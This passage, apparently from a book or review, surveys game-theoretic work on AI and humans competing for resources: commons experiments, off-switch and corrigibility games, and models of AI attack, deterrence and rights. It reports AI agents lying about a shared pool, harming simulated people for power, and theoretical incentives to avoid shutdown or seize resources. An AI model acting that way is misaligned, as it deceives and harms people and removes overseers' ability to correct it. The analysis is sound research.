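In GovSim and the electricity experiment, all agents had the same powers. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested what happens when one agent has more power than the others. Its design comes from an experiment with people that James Cox, Ostrom and James Walker reported in 2011. Four players share a pool of $120. Each earns $1 for every $3 it takes, plus a quarter of what everyone leaves in the pool. A player who takes $3 therefore gains $1 and loses 75 cents from its share of the pool, but costs the group $3.

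Borah's version lasts up to 12 rounds. The money left in the pool doubles after each round, up to $120, but the pool collapses if less than $12 is left. In the equal game, four copies of one model choose at the same time and can take up to $30 each. In a second game, one of them is a "boss" that has the same limit but chooses last, after seeing what the others took. In a third game, a "king" also chooses last but can take everything that remains. In the fourth game, the king also tells the others the size of the pool and can lie about it.

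Borah ran eleven models five times in each game. The table shows how many of the five runs lasted all 12 rounds for each of the six models he analyses most closely.

| Model | Equal players | Boss | King | King who can lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

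Across all eleven models, the proportion of runs that survived was 35% lower with a boss than with equal players, 73% lower with a king and 87% lower with a king who could lie. When the six models in the table played the king, they announced a false figure in 108 of 115 rounds. Most of them understated the size of the pool, which encouraged the other players to take less and leave more for the king.

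Borah attributes the collapses mainly to the powerful agent. GPT-4o-mini's king took 96% of what the others had left, and the pool collapsed after one round. But the weaker agents sometimes overused the pool too. Under a king, GPT-5's "peasants" took more than an equal share of the sustainable amount in 64% of their decisions, and o4-mini's did so every time. In some of their written reasoning, the GPT-5 peasants treated restraint as futile because the king could take whatever they saved. The weaker side can therefore have a reason to drain a shared resource before the stronger side does, much as fear of attack can make a side attack first.

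In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini always picked a sustainable amount when asked to, and all six models were nearly perfect at calculating how the pool would regrow, so an inability to do the sums does not explain the collapses.

To check whether the word "king" had led the models to play a greedy ruler, Borah replaced the titles with neutral names such as "Agent D" for two models. GPT-4o-mini still collapsed in all five runs and GPT-4o still survived in all five. This is good evidence that the titles did not drive the results for those two models, but the other nine may have behaved differently. Five runs per game is also few, especially since Borah used settings that minimise variation in a model's answers.

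The comparison with people is weaker because the 19 human kings in the 2011 experiment played only one round, while the models had up to eleven more rounds after their first and so had a stronger reason to preserve the pool. The human kings took $18.16 on average. In their first round, GPT-4o's kings took $17.40 and GPT-4o-mini's took $72.60. GPT-4o's similar figure does not show that it was as restrained as a person would have been in its place.

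How a game is presented also affects people's behaviour. In another version of the 2011 experiment, each player chose how much of their own money to put into a shared fund, instead of how much to take from a shared pool. The possible payoffs were the same, but the players in the king's position took only 63 cents on average. A model whose behaviour changes with the description of a game is similar to people in this respect, but this sensitivity makes any single experiment a poor basis for predictions.

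### Simulated people and AI under scarcity

None of these simulations directly represents a conflict between humans and AI. *ALYMPICS* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2023) is a forerunner of simulations that do. In it, five GPT-4 agents played the residents of a town in a drought. The residents had different incomes and together needed 50 units of water a day. In the driest setting, only 10 to 20 units were available, and they were auctioned to the highest bidders. The two residents with the lowest incomes each survived the 20 days in only one of ten runs. The auction never sold more water than there was, so the residents could not overuse it, but the poorest usually did not get enough to live on.

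*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) simulates an isolated town where a robot lives with two humans, one of them its owner. Each of the three starts with 15 units of food, needs three a day to stay healthy, and can get more only from the others. Different language models control the robot, and GPT-4o makes the humans' decisions. Over three runs per model, an automated judge counted an average of 4.3 unethical acts per run for DeepSeek-R1, fewer than one for DeepSeek-V3 and none for GPT-4o. Most of DeepSeek-R1's unethical acts were spying. None of the robots stole food or physically harmed anyone.

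These runs are weak evidence about scarcity, because the robots ate too little and starved within about three days with 8 to 12 units of food left. Chen and colleagues also tried a more extreme start, in which the robot had no food, its owner had 10 units and the other human had 100. They recorded only the robot's plan for the first day. Ten plans by DeepSeek-R1 contained 36 violations, 17 of them theft, while DeepSeek-V3's contained none. Adding an instruction to behave ethically reduced DeepSeek-R1's count to zero.

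The robot's instructions described the competition for food as a zero-sum game, mentioned that the robot could rob people, and included the line "Avoiding death is always your top priority." An AI that takes food after reading this may be following its instructions or pursuing a goal of its own, and the test can't distinguish between the two. Another version used a manipulative prompt designed to override the models' safety training. Each model committed between 181 and 244 violations with this prompt and none without it. The results are better evidence of what a badly instructed AI agent might do than of what goals AI systems have of their own.

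In *Survival at Any Cost?* (Mohammadi and Yavari, 2025), four copies of a model have to survive for 13 turns, each using one unit of power per turn. They can draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid, which yields 10 units at a time. Mohammadi and Yavari tell them that the grid supplies hospitals and homes, that using it harms people, and that harming people is wrong. In the scarcest of three settings, all four can survive if each takes 2.5 units from the battery. In the other two, they start with enough power to survive without taking any.

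The eleven models behaved very differently from one another. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini Flash 1.5 8B almost never tapped the grid. Copies of Qwen-2.5-72B tapped it an average of 31 times per run when power was scarce, out of at most 52 opportunities, and still 20 times when they had plenty. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the eleven models, but it can't fully explain Qwen's behaviour, since the Qwen agents often harmed people to get power they didn't need.

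Agents that spared the humans did not manage their shared battery well. Only about half of them survived, although an equal split would have saved them all. Across all models, hardly any agent gave power to another.

The humans in this experiment can be harmed but can't cut off the grid, bargain or switch an agent off, so harming them carries no risk for the agents. The experiment therefore tests whether a model gives weight to human welfare when told that it should, not what the model would do if it expected people to resist.

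Instructions made a large difference here too. When Mohammadi and Yavari added moral guidance to the prompt, Qwen's taps fell from 31 to 21 in the scarcest setting and from 20 to 2 in the most abundant one. Under scarcity, taps fell further, to 7, when the simulation sent each agent that had tapped the grid a message saying that it felt guilty, and to 4 when the agent also kept a record of these feelings. Mohammadi and Yavari call this emotional self-regulation. Since the "guilt" reaches the model as text, it may be more accurate to say that a well-timed reminder works better than one given in advance.

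An AI could also advise the users of a commons instead of competing with them. Borah's reasoning tests cover some of the skills it would need, such as forecasting how a pool will regrow. Some models did worse at telling from past figures whether a king was lying about the size of the pool. On 50 of these questions, o4-mini was always right, while GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B were right about 5% of the time. A town that relied on an AI to check how much water the data centre was pumping would need to choose the model carefully. A high score on these questions would not prove that the AI could be trusted with a share of the water, since o4-mini's own groups exhausted the pool in every game with a boss or king.

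## Giving the AI the same objective as the humans

People who compete with an AI system for water or electricity can defend their share or bargain over it. They would need to do neither if the system's only goal were to give them what they want. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a game, which researchers now usually call an assistance game. (Inverse reinforcement learning means working out from someone's behaviour what they are trying to achieve.)

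The game has two players, a human and an AI. In each round, both see the state of the world, *s*, and choose their actions, *h* and *a*. Both then receive the same payoff,

*R*(*s*, *h*, *a*; θ),

where θ stands for what the human wants. The human knows θ. The AI knows the formula but starts with only a probability for each possible θ, and it has to learn more from what the human does.

Receiving the human's payoff is different from copying the human's desires. A robot that watches people in the morning could learn that they want coffee, but as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, nobody wants the robot to want coffee. When the resource is rival, as electricity is, an AI system that copied the town's desire for it would be one more competitor for the region's 100 units, whereas one that received the town's payoff would want the town to have them.

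We can see the effect by taking Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma and replacing the AI's payoffs with the humans'.

| | AI: attack | AI: restraint |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans: attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 5000 |
| **Humans: restraint** | 0, 0 | 3000, 3000 |

This is a common-interest game. The opposed part, which is half the difference between the two payoffs, is now 0 in every cell. Whatever the humans do, the AI does better by holding back. With these numbers the humans would still attack, and the AI would let them. But the payoff of 5000 includes resources that the AI would otherwise have spent on a goal of its own. If it spent them on the humans' goals instead, the humans would gain little by shutting it down and would lose its help, so peace would probably be worth more to them than an attack.

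### Learning what the human wants

Two players with the same payoff can still do badly if one of them doesn't know what it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a person and a robot making office supplies. The person goes first and makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

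If θ is 0.49, the person likes staples slightly more and would make two of them if working alone. A robot that took this choice at face value would conclude that θ was below one half, probably well below, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. The person does better to make one of each. Their own work is then worth 0.02 less, but the robot responds by making 50 of each, worth 50. The human therefore has a reason to teach the AI, and the AI has a reason to learn, even though neither has this as a goal.

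The lesson works only if the robot recognises it as a lesson. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate the best pair of strategies for players who can coordinate perfectly before the game starts, but they do not address what happens when several pairs are equally good. The town and the data centre faced this problem when they had to choose the same technical standard.

Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how a robot that misreads people can become impossible to correct in time. A person and a robot have stacked two blocks and have two left to place. One possible shape needs both of these beside the stack, while the other needs one beside it and one on top. The person wants the first shape and puts a block at the side. The robot assumes that people act as if they were working alone, so it thinks someone who wanted the second shape would have been equally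 likely to choose the side or the top. If its initial probability for the first shape was *b*, its new probability is

*b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/2) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

A robot that starts out 80% sure of the second shape raises its probability for the first from 20% to only 33%, so it puts the last block on top. If it starts out more than two thirds sure of the wrong shape, the person can do nothing with the third block to prevent the mistake.

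A robot that expects people to signal their goals instead reasons that someone who wanted the second shape would have put the block on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. This robot learns the right goal from one move, however wrong its earlier belief was. Lazarski and Fisac prove this for cases in which signalling a goal requires no sacrifice and the person makes almost no mistakes. They checked the result by calculation on the block example, which leaves open whether real people would signal this way.

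### The off-switch game

People may still want to switch off an AI that is trying to help them, for example because it has misunderstood what they want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether the AI would let them. Suppose an AI system receives the same payoff as the town and plans to cut power to the workshops for an evening to fill the water tower. It assigns probability 0.6 to the plan being worth +10 to the town and 0.4 to it being worth −10. The system can switch itself off, announce the plan and let the town decide, or act before anyone can stop it.

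| AI system's choice | If the plan is good (0.6) | If the plan is bad (0.4) | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the town decide | 10 | 0 | 6 |

The last row assumes the town knows whether the plan is good and presses the off-switch only if it's bad. Deferring is then worth 4 more than acting because the town prevents an average harm of 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an AI with the human's payoff never does worse by deferring to a human who always decides correctly, and does strictly better if it thinks the plan could turn out good or bad. In Saklakov's takeover model, a shutdown deprived the system of all its later rewards, whereas this system loses nothing it values when the town stops a bad plan.

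But the town can make mistakes. If it errs with probability *e*, whether the plan is good or bad, deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.4 × 10 × *e* = 6 − 10*e*.

This is more than the 2 from acting at once only if *e* is below 0.4. Deferring to a town that decided by coin toss would be worth 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. In their model, people are less likely to make errors when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the AI's choice depends on only five statistics.

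Even a human who makes no mistakes may lack information that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI that has code for deleting a user's files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system her computer runs, and only the AI knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Each cell shows what both players get if the code runs, and they get 0 if it doesn't.

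| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. Both do better if the AI runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, for an average of 1.75. An AI with exactly the user's payoff would therefore sometimes act without asking her. If it could tell her which code it had, it could always defer to her, and she could decide every case correctly, for an average of 2.

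An AI system that ran the region's grid would also know much that the town council did not, so it would matter how well it could explain its plans. However, Garber and colleagues prove that in some games the AI defers less when the human has more information, or when the two can exchange a limited amount of it rather than none.

### When the AI stops deferring

As an AI learns what people want, it becomes more confident and has less reason to ask them. In the example, if the AI thinks its plan is good with probability *p*, and *p* is more than one half, it defers to the town only while the town's error rate is below 1 − *p*.

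| Probability that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to a town that never errs | Error rate above which the AI stops deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

This is not always a fault. If the AI's plans are good 99% of the time and the town misjudges 5% of them, the town gets better results when the AI doesn't ask. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows more generally that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on their underlying preferences can always do better than one that follows their literal orders. The danger is an AI that is more confident than it should be. Milli and colleagues also study robots that are wrong about what people care about, and suggest that robots should decide when to obey but err on the side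 of obedience.

Confidence also matters less when a mistake could be disastrous. Suppose the AI is 99% sure that an action will gain 10, but there is a 1% chance that it will lose 500. Acting at once has an expected value of 4.9, and the AI should defer as long as the town errs less than about a third of the time. An AI that is nearly certain can therefore remain easy to correct if it gives enough weight to rare disasters.

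Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate that exaggerating the AI's uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer to the human but makes it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that their model assumes the AI can learn only from the human's decision. An AI with other sources of information might disable its off-switch, find out more and then decide by itself. The AI has less reason to ask if waiting for an answer does harm. In the example, an AI that was 95% sure would stop asking if the delay lowered the payoff by more than 0.5.

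A more serious objection is that the AI's model of human preferences may contain an error that the AI doesn't account for. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which an AI can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases the programmers have made a sign error, and the AI calculates the bad result as +54 instead of −50. The faulty AI then takes the risky action whatever the human tells it, because it believes the action is worth either 2 or 54, and both are greater than 1. In one case out of 20, the AI is faulty and the result is bad. This reduces the human's expected payoff by 2.5, which is more than all the other cases together could add.

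Adding a shutdown command does not help, because the AI uses the same faulty formula to decide whether to obey it. The AI is uncertain about what the human wants, but it does not consider that the formula might be wrong.

Carey considers hard-coding the AI to obey shutdown commands. The human can then order the safe action and shut the AI down if it disobeys, for an average payoff of 0.9. But a faulty AI will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can. Rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown also has problems. If the reward is too large, even an AI that works properly shuts down and does nothing useful. If the reward only makes up for what the AI would lose once the human can press the button, a slight benefit from avoiding the button is enough to make the AI avoid it. Carey argues that a shutdown mechanism should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one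 small module that engineers can verify, rather than on a flawless model of everything people value.

Training might also fail to give the AI the human's payoff. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result assumes an AI that is already trying to maximise that payoff, and describes building one as a difficult open problem. It proposes a way to alter any goal so that an agent with the altered goal shuts down on command and tries neither to cause nor to prevent the command. Developers would then not need to specify human preferences correctly, but they would still have to ensure that the AI adopted the altered goal. If training produces an AI that cares partly about people and partly about something else, its interests again conflict in part with those of humans, as in Mohseni's bargain between humans and a partly aligned AI.

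### Experiments on working together

In most experiments where AI and people work towards a shared goal, the experimenters write that goal into the game, which avoids the problem of training the AI to have the right objective. These experiments test whether an AI can coordinate with people and, in some cases, infer what they want.

The best-known test comes from the video game Overcooked, which Micah Carroll and colleagues adapted for research in 2019. Two cooks in a small kitchen put onions into pots and deliver soup, and both receive the same reward for each delivery. Agents can get very good at this by playing with copies of themselves, but they often fail with new partners because they learned habits that only their copies share. For example, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* that some of the agents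 they had trained preferred to set off clockwise in a ring-shaped kitchen, while others preferred anticlockwise.

Zhang and colleagues used these differences to train a better partner. They trained several agents separately in many randomly generated kitchens and saved versions of each at different levels of skill. They then trained a final agent to work with all of them and to predict what would happen next, which required it to anticipate its partner. In a test, 73 people played with this agent and five rivals in random order. Four of the rivals had trained in the test kitchens, which were new to the final agent. People scored higher with the new agent than with any rival and found it more adaptable and less frustrating. It also seemed to adjust to its partner's skill. In one situation, it walked to an almost full pot if its partner was a beginner, so that at least one soup got done, but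 used the nearest pot if its partner was an expert.

Working with people is still harder for these agents than working with other AI agents. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), 40 people played Overcooked with several kinds of agent. Mixed teams generally scored lower than pairs of AI agents, apparently because some people had little experience with the game. People may also change their role when their partner is an AI. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports that they tended to deliver the dishes themselves instead of putting onions in the pot, although this made no visible difference to the team's score.

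An Overcooked agent knows from the start that its partner wants soup, whereas in a full assistance game it would have to find out what its partner wants. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents such a game, set in a version of Minecraft, where players build with blocks. Only the human can see the house plan. Both players gain 1 point for each correct change to a block and lose 1 for each wrong one. There are more than 10^400 possible goals, compared with fewer than 20 in earlier work.

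A standard learning method failed at this game. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network to predict the house and the human's next actions, and used its predictions to plan the assistant's moves. Working with a simulated human, the new assistant built 26% of the house and reduced the human's building actions from 245 to 179.

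In a test, each human participant built the same house five times, once for practice and then, in random order, alone and with each of three assistants. They rated the new assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 on average on a five-point scale, compared with 4.0 for a human expert and 1.7 for an AI that had learned by imitating the expert. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. When a participant broke one or two misplaced blocks, the new assistant often responded to the correction by breaking the other misplaced blocks.

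In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) used a language model for a related task, in which a person and a robot built something together but each saw only its own view of the goal. The system tried to infer the person's goal, planned and talked with them, and checked that its actions were physically possible. Teams needed fewer steps and people trusted the robot more than when it didn't try to infer their goal or used a policy it had learned in advance.

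These results are good evidence that an AI can help someone whose goal it has to guess, at least in a small world. They are weaker evidence about competition for resources, because the assistants had no other use for the blocks or onions. During training in Minecraft, a program could also compare every block with the plan, but no program can check an AI's actions against what a town wants. In one variant, Laidlaw and colleagues rewarded the assistant only for its own correct blocks. They warn that this could easily bring back a conflict by encouraging the assistant to stop the human from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

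### When one AI serves many people

An AI given the same payoff as one person takes on that person's conflicts with everyone else. If it served only the company that owned the data centre, the town would still face a competitor for the 100 units. If it served the whole town, the two districts would compete for what it provided.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) studies an AI that acts for several people with different preferences and tries to maximise the sum of their payoffs, which is only one of the rules it could follow. Suppose the AI system needs hardly any electricity and has to divide the 100 units between the northern and southern districts, each of which had 20 before it arrived. The south's payoff is 10 times the square root of its units. The north has the hospital, and its payoff is 30 times the square root of its units.

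| Rule | Units (north, south) | Payoffs (north, south) | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 50, 50 | 212.1, 70.7 | 282.8 |
| Largest total payoff | 90, 10 | 284.6, 31.6 | 316.2 |
| Best result for the worse-off district | 10, 90 | 94.9, 94.9 | 189.7 |
| Largest total payoff, with at least 20 units each | 80, 20 | 268.3, 44.7 | 313.0 |

Maximising the total leaves the south with half its baseline, which is dispossession even though the AI system seeks no resources for itself and wastes none. Helping the worse-off district as much as possible dispossesses the north instead. Guaranteeing each district its baseline prevents both outcomes and lowers the largest possible total by only 1%, but the south then gains nothing from the extra 60 units.

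All these rules except equal shares require the AI system to compare one district's payoffs with the other's, but no meter can show that a unit is worth three times as much in the north. Nash's bargaining solution avoids the comparison. If the disagreement point is the 20 units each district had before, it gives each district 50 units, whether the north's payoffs are three times as large as the south's or 300 times. For the same reason, it ignores the possibility that the hospital's need really is greater.

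The AI system also has to learn the payoffs from people who gain by misleading it. Suppose electricity is worth the same to both districts, and the AI system maximises the total of the payoffs they report. Each district can be honest or claim three times its true payoff. The table shows how many units each district receives, with the north's first.

| | South: honest | South: exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
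| **North: honest** | 50, 50 | 10, 90 |
| **North: exaggerates** | 90, 10 | 50, 50 |

This is the same contest of modest and large claims, but both players are now human and the AI system has taken the grid operator's place. Under other rules, the districts gain from different lies. If the AI system favours the worse-off district, each district gains by claiming that electricity does it little good. Under Nash's solution, a district gains nothing by multiplying all its reported payoffs by the same number, but it could raise its share to about 53 units by pretending to value its last unit as much as its first. If the shares are always equal, neither district has a reason to lie, because its share doesn't depend on what it says it needs.

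The problem is hard to avoid. In 1973 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that, when there are more than two possible outcomes, almost any method of collective decision either sometimes gives someone a reason to misrepresent their preferences or lets one person decide alone. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, a second paper by Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), looks for a way around this result by having people work for themselves before the AI helps them. Their work earns them something and shows the AI what they value, so anyone who wants to mislead it has to do work that is less useful to them. If people get enough of their total payoff from their own work, they reveal their preferences truthfully.

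In the town, the AI system could watch how each district used its original 20 units for a month before dividing the 100. Those 20 units are worth 44.7 to a district. If the other district were honest, a successful lie would raise a district's share from 50 units to 90, which is worth an extra 24.2 a month. If the division lasted only one month, the district would lose overall if lying meant wasting more than about 16 of its 20 units during the trial. If the division lasted a year, the lie would gain the district about 290, so it would come out ahead even if it had to waste all 20. This safeguard weakens as the AI system provides more compared with what people produce for themselves.

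## Changing the game with rights, repeated trade and penalties

A district that gains by lying this month may lose next month if the other district notices and stops being honest too. The town and the AI system are in a similar position, because they share a grid and have to deal with each other repeatedly. The prospect of future dealings can restrain both sides even if neither cares about the other, and laws can strengthen that restraint by increasing the rewards for peace or the penalties for violations.

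### How retaliation can sustain restraint

Suppose humans and an AI system play Salib and Goldstein's prisoner's dilemma once a year. Each year, both sides get 3000 if they both hold back and 1000 if they both attack, while a side that attacks when the other holds back gets 5000. Each side plans to hold back until the other attacks, and then to attack every year after that.

Under these plans, an attacker gains 2000 in the year of the attack and loses 2000 in every year after it. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a side gives to the next round compared with the present one. It is low if the side is impatient or doubts that there will be another round. Restraint is worth 3000/(1 − δ), while attacking is worth 5000 + 1000δ/(1 − δ), so restraint is at least as good if

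δ ≥ (5000 − 3000) / (5000 − 1000) = 0.5.

In the game where two large claims overload the region's power lines, the payoffs are 70, 50 and 40 units, so by the same formula δ must be at least two thirds. Retaliation is a weaker threat there because it takes only 10 units a round from the side that first made a large claim. An AI system that expected a 50% chance of shutdown before the next round could weight that round at no more than 0.5, so the threat would not stop it from making large claims.

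Permanent retaliation is also dangerous if either side can make a mistake, since one faulty meter could end the peace forever. A milder strategy, tit for tat, copies the opponent's last move. It won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. With payoffs of 5000, 3000 and 1000, tit for tat restrains an opponent whose δ is at least two thirds. But if both players use it and one misreads the other's move, they take turns attacking until one of them leaves an attack unanswered.

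Repetition makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it, because attacking in every round is still an equilibrium. Restraint also breaks down if both sides know which round is the last. Nobody can retaliate after that round, so both attack in it. They then have nothing to lose by attacking in the round before, and so on back to the start. Patient sides can also sustain very unequal arrangements, as long as each gets more than it would from endless conflict. A threat of retaliation can therefore prevent waste and still leave the town below its baseline.

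### When one attack ends the game

A victim can retaliate only if it can still act. If an attack disables the other side permanently, the winner may be able to collect 5000 in every later year. Attacking is then worth 5000/(1 − δ), more than the 3000/(1 − δ) from restraint for any δ. Greater patience no longer makes peace more attractive, because a patient attacker also places more value on its future gains from winning.

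Many attacks would only have some chance of disabling the victim. Call that chance *d*, and suppose that a victim that can still fight retaliates in every later round. Restraint is at least as good as attacking if

δ(1 − *d*) ≥ 0.5.

If δ is 0.9, the victim needs at least a 56% chance of being able to hit back. If the chance is below 50%, even the most patient attacker won't be deterred. Nuclear powers hide submarines at sea so that they can still hit back after an attack. The town could likewise keep off-switches in several places, although the AI system might see them as preparation for an attack.

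### Why a right not to be harmed does little

Salib and Goldstein argue that a law forbidding AI systems to attack people would not deter them, because a system that already expects humans to shut it down has nothing more to lose from a legal penalty. They look instead for rights that would give such a system a reason to remain peaceful.

One obvious right to give an AI system is the right not to be shut down, deleted or given new goals. Humans could still make the system work for them all the time, so Salib and Goldstein replace the humans' option to attack it with an option to exploit it. The humans' payoff is listed first.

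| | AI: attack | AI: obey |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans: exploit** | 1000, 1000 | 3500, 1500 |
| **Humans: leave it alone** | 0, 5000 | 3000, 3000 |

Humans do better by exploiting the AI whatever it does, and an exploited AI gets 1500 by obeying and 1000 by attacking. The only equilibrium is therefore for humans to exploit and the AI to obey, which is better for both than war. But this peace would be at risk if humans became kinder and left the AI alone, because the AI could then gain 2000 by attacking them.

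The right also works only for some payoffs. As the earlier arithmetic with a payoff of 3999 showed, a one-sided attack may leave too little to divide to make both the AI prefer obedience and humans prefer exploitation. Humans would also lose by respecting the right, because it benefits the AI only by taking something from them. A company could obey the letter of the law by keeping an old system but moving nearly all its computers to a successor. An AI system that foresaw this would have little reason to rely on the right.

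### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Salib and Goldstein propose a different set of rights, which would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue when they are harmed. Corporations already have all three. A contract solves a small prisoner's dilemma that arises whenever one side has to trust the other to deliver. Suppose the town agrees to supply cooling water in return for electricity. If both sides deliver, each gets 3. If neither does, each gets 1. If only one delivers, it gets 0 and the other gets 5.

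Without a court, both sides would cheat, so they would not make the agreement. In Salib and Goldstein's example, when one side cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other side gets 0. If a court can make the cheat pay compensation, each gets 2 after legal costs. Each side then does best by keeping the agreement, whatever the other does.

Humans and an AI system cannot use a contract to promise not to destroy each other, because a destroyed party cannot sue and the courts might be gone too. But a court can enforce a contract for one delivery of water. The other rights protect what the AI system gains from such contracts. Without property rights, its owner could seize its earnings. If humans were free to destroy it, their offers would be closer to threats. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight or to keep their activities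 private, because these could quickly shift the balance of power or make it harder to measure.

Their argument for peace is that small contracts can go on indefinitely, whereas a successful attack happens once. In their model, each round of trade brings both sides 3. After 1,667 rounds, each has earned 5001, more than the 5000 from a one-sided attack. The table becomes

| | AI: attack | AI: trade |
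|---|---|---|
| **Humans: attack** | 1000, 1000 | 5000, 0 |
| **Humans: trade** | 0, 5000 | more than 5000, more than 5000 |

This result depends on ignoring any preference for earlier payoffs. Salib and Goldstein say that including one would generally just mean more rounds, but that is true only up to a point. With a discount factor of δ per round, an endless series of payments of 3 is worth 3/(1 − δ). If δ is 0.999, the total is 3000, and more rounds can't raise it to 5000. Trade matches the attack only if δ is at least 0.9994. If the sides trade every day, they need to value a payoff a year away at about 80% of one today, which is fairly undemanding. If they trade once a year, hardly anyone would be patient enough. The outcome therefore depends on how much trade brings in per year compared with what an attacker could seize.

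In another respect, the model understates the case for trade, because it leaves out the 3000 that each side got in the original game by pursuing its own goals in peace. Sides that trade could presumably still do this, so trade would have to add only 2000. That would take 667 rounds without discounting or, with discounting, a δ of at least 0.9985.

A more doubtful assumption is that the payoff from attacking replaces everything the attacker has earned so far. A war might destroy the electricity an AI system had stored, but not the value of work it had already finished. In the three-round game in Salib and Goldstein's appendix, trade brings 4 a round and a one-sided attack brings 10. Three rounds of trade bring 12, so trading appears better than attacking. But an attacker that kept the 8 it had earned in the first two rounds would have 18 after attacking in the last. Each side would then expect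 an attack in the last round, which would give it a reason to attack in the round before, and so on back to the first, as in any such game with a known last round.

Mutual attack is still an equilibrium in the revised table. The game is now an assurance game, where each side needs enough confidence that the other will keep trading. If peace is worth *P*, a side should trade only if it thinks the probability that the other will trade is at least 1000/(*P* − 4000).

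| Value of peace to each side | Confidence needed |
|---|---|
| 5001 | 99.9% |
| 6000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 17% |

Peace that is barely more valuable than victory is therefore very fragile. Salib and Goldstein expect the gains from trade to be far larger, and they think the law could also create confidence that trade will continue. Humans can take everything a weak AI system produces, so paying it instead would be a costly signal that they intend to keep trading. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights before AI systems become dangerous, as soon as the systems can use them to their advantage. Today's systems sometimes cannot, and the two cite a chatbot that a customer talked into an 80% discount on an £8,000 order.

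One objection is that people might be unable to withdraw these rights later. Salib and Goldstein reply that if AI systems had tried and failed to seize power, people would probably unite to override their rights. This reassures humans, but it also weakens the promise to AI systems that have done nothing wrong, because people might withdraw their rights too after other AI systems attacked.

Some evidence suggests that trade promotes peace among people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade were more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade to peace as to conflict. But the people in all these groups had similar needs and abilities,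 so the research cannot show whether trade would restrain an AI system that had little use for humans.

### If the AI gains nothing from trade

Mohseni argues that rights to trade protect humans only while trade is worth more to the AI system than taking humans' resources. Repeating the trade doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the system produces 100 units of output per round with human help and full use of the region's resources, and 95 without humans. If it leaves humans the 10% of resources they need to stay at their baseline, it produces 90 with their help. It therefore gains 5 units every round by taking over.

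With a δ of 0.99, those gains add up to 500, so the system would accept any one-off loss from conflict below that. With a δ of 0.9, they add up to only 50. The more patient system is more dangerous here, because a single fight to seize the resources brings lasting gains. In Salib and Goldstein's model, by contrast, trade keeps bringing gains indefinitely, while conquest has a fixed value.

Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal fails if humans have nothing to offer, but doubt this will happen soon. Humans may remain better at some tasks, such as delicate manual work, and could keep a comparative advantage even if AI did everything better. They could also sell resources they own, though this gives an AI system a reason for peace only until it has bought what it wants. A system short of energy, which humans also need, might build fusion reactors and then be short of chips instead. Even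 then, human help might be worth less to the system than the resources people need.

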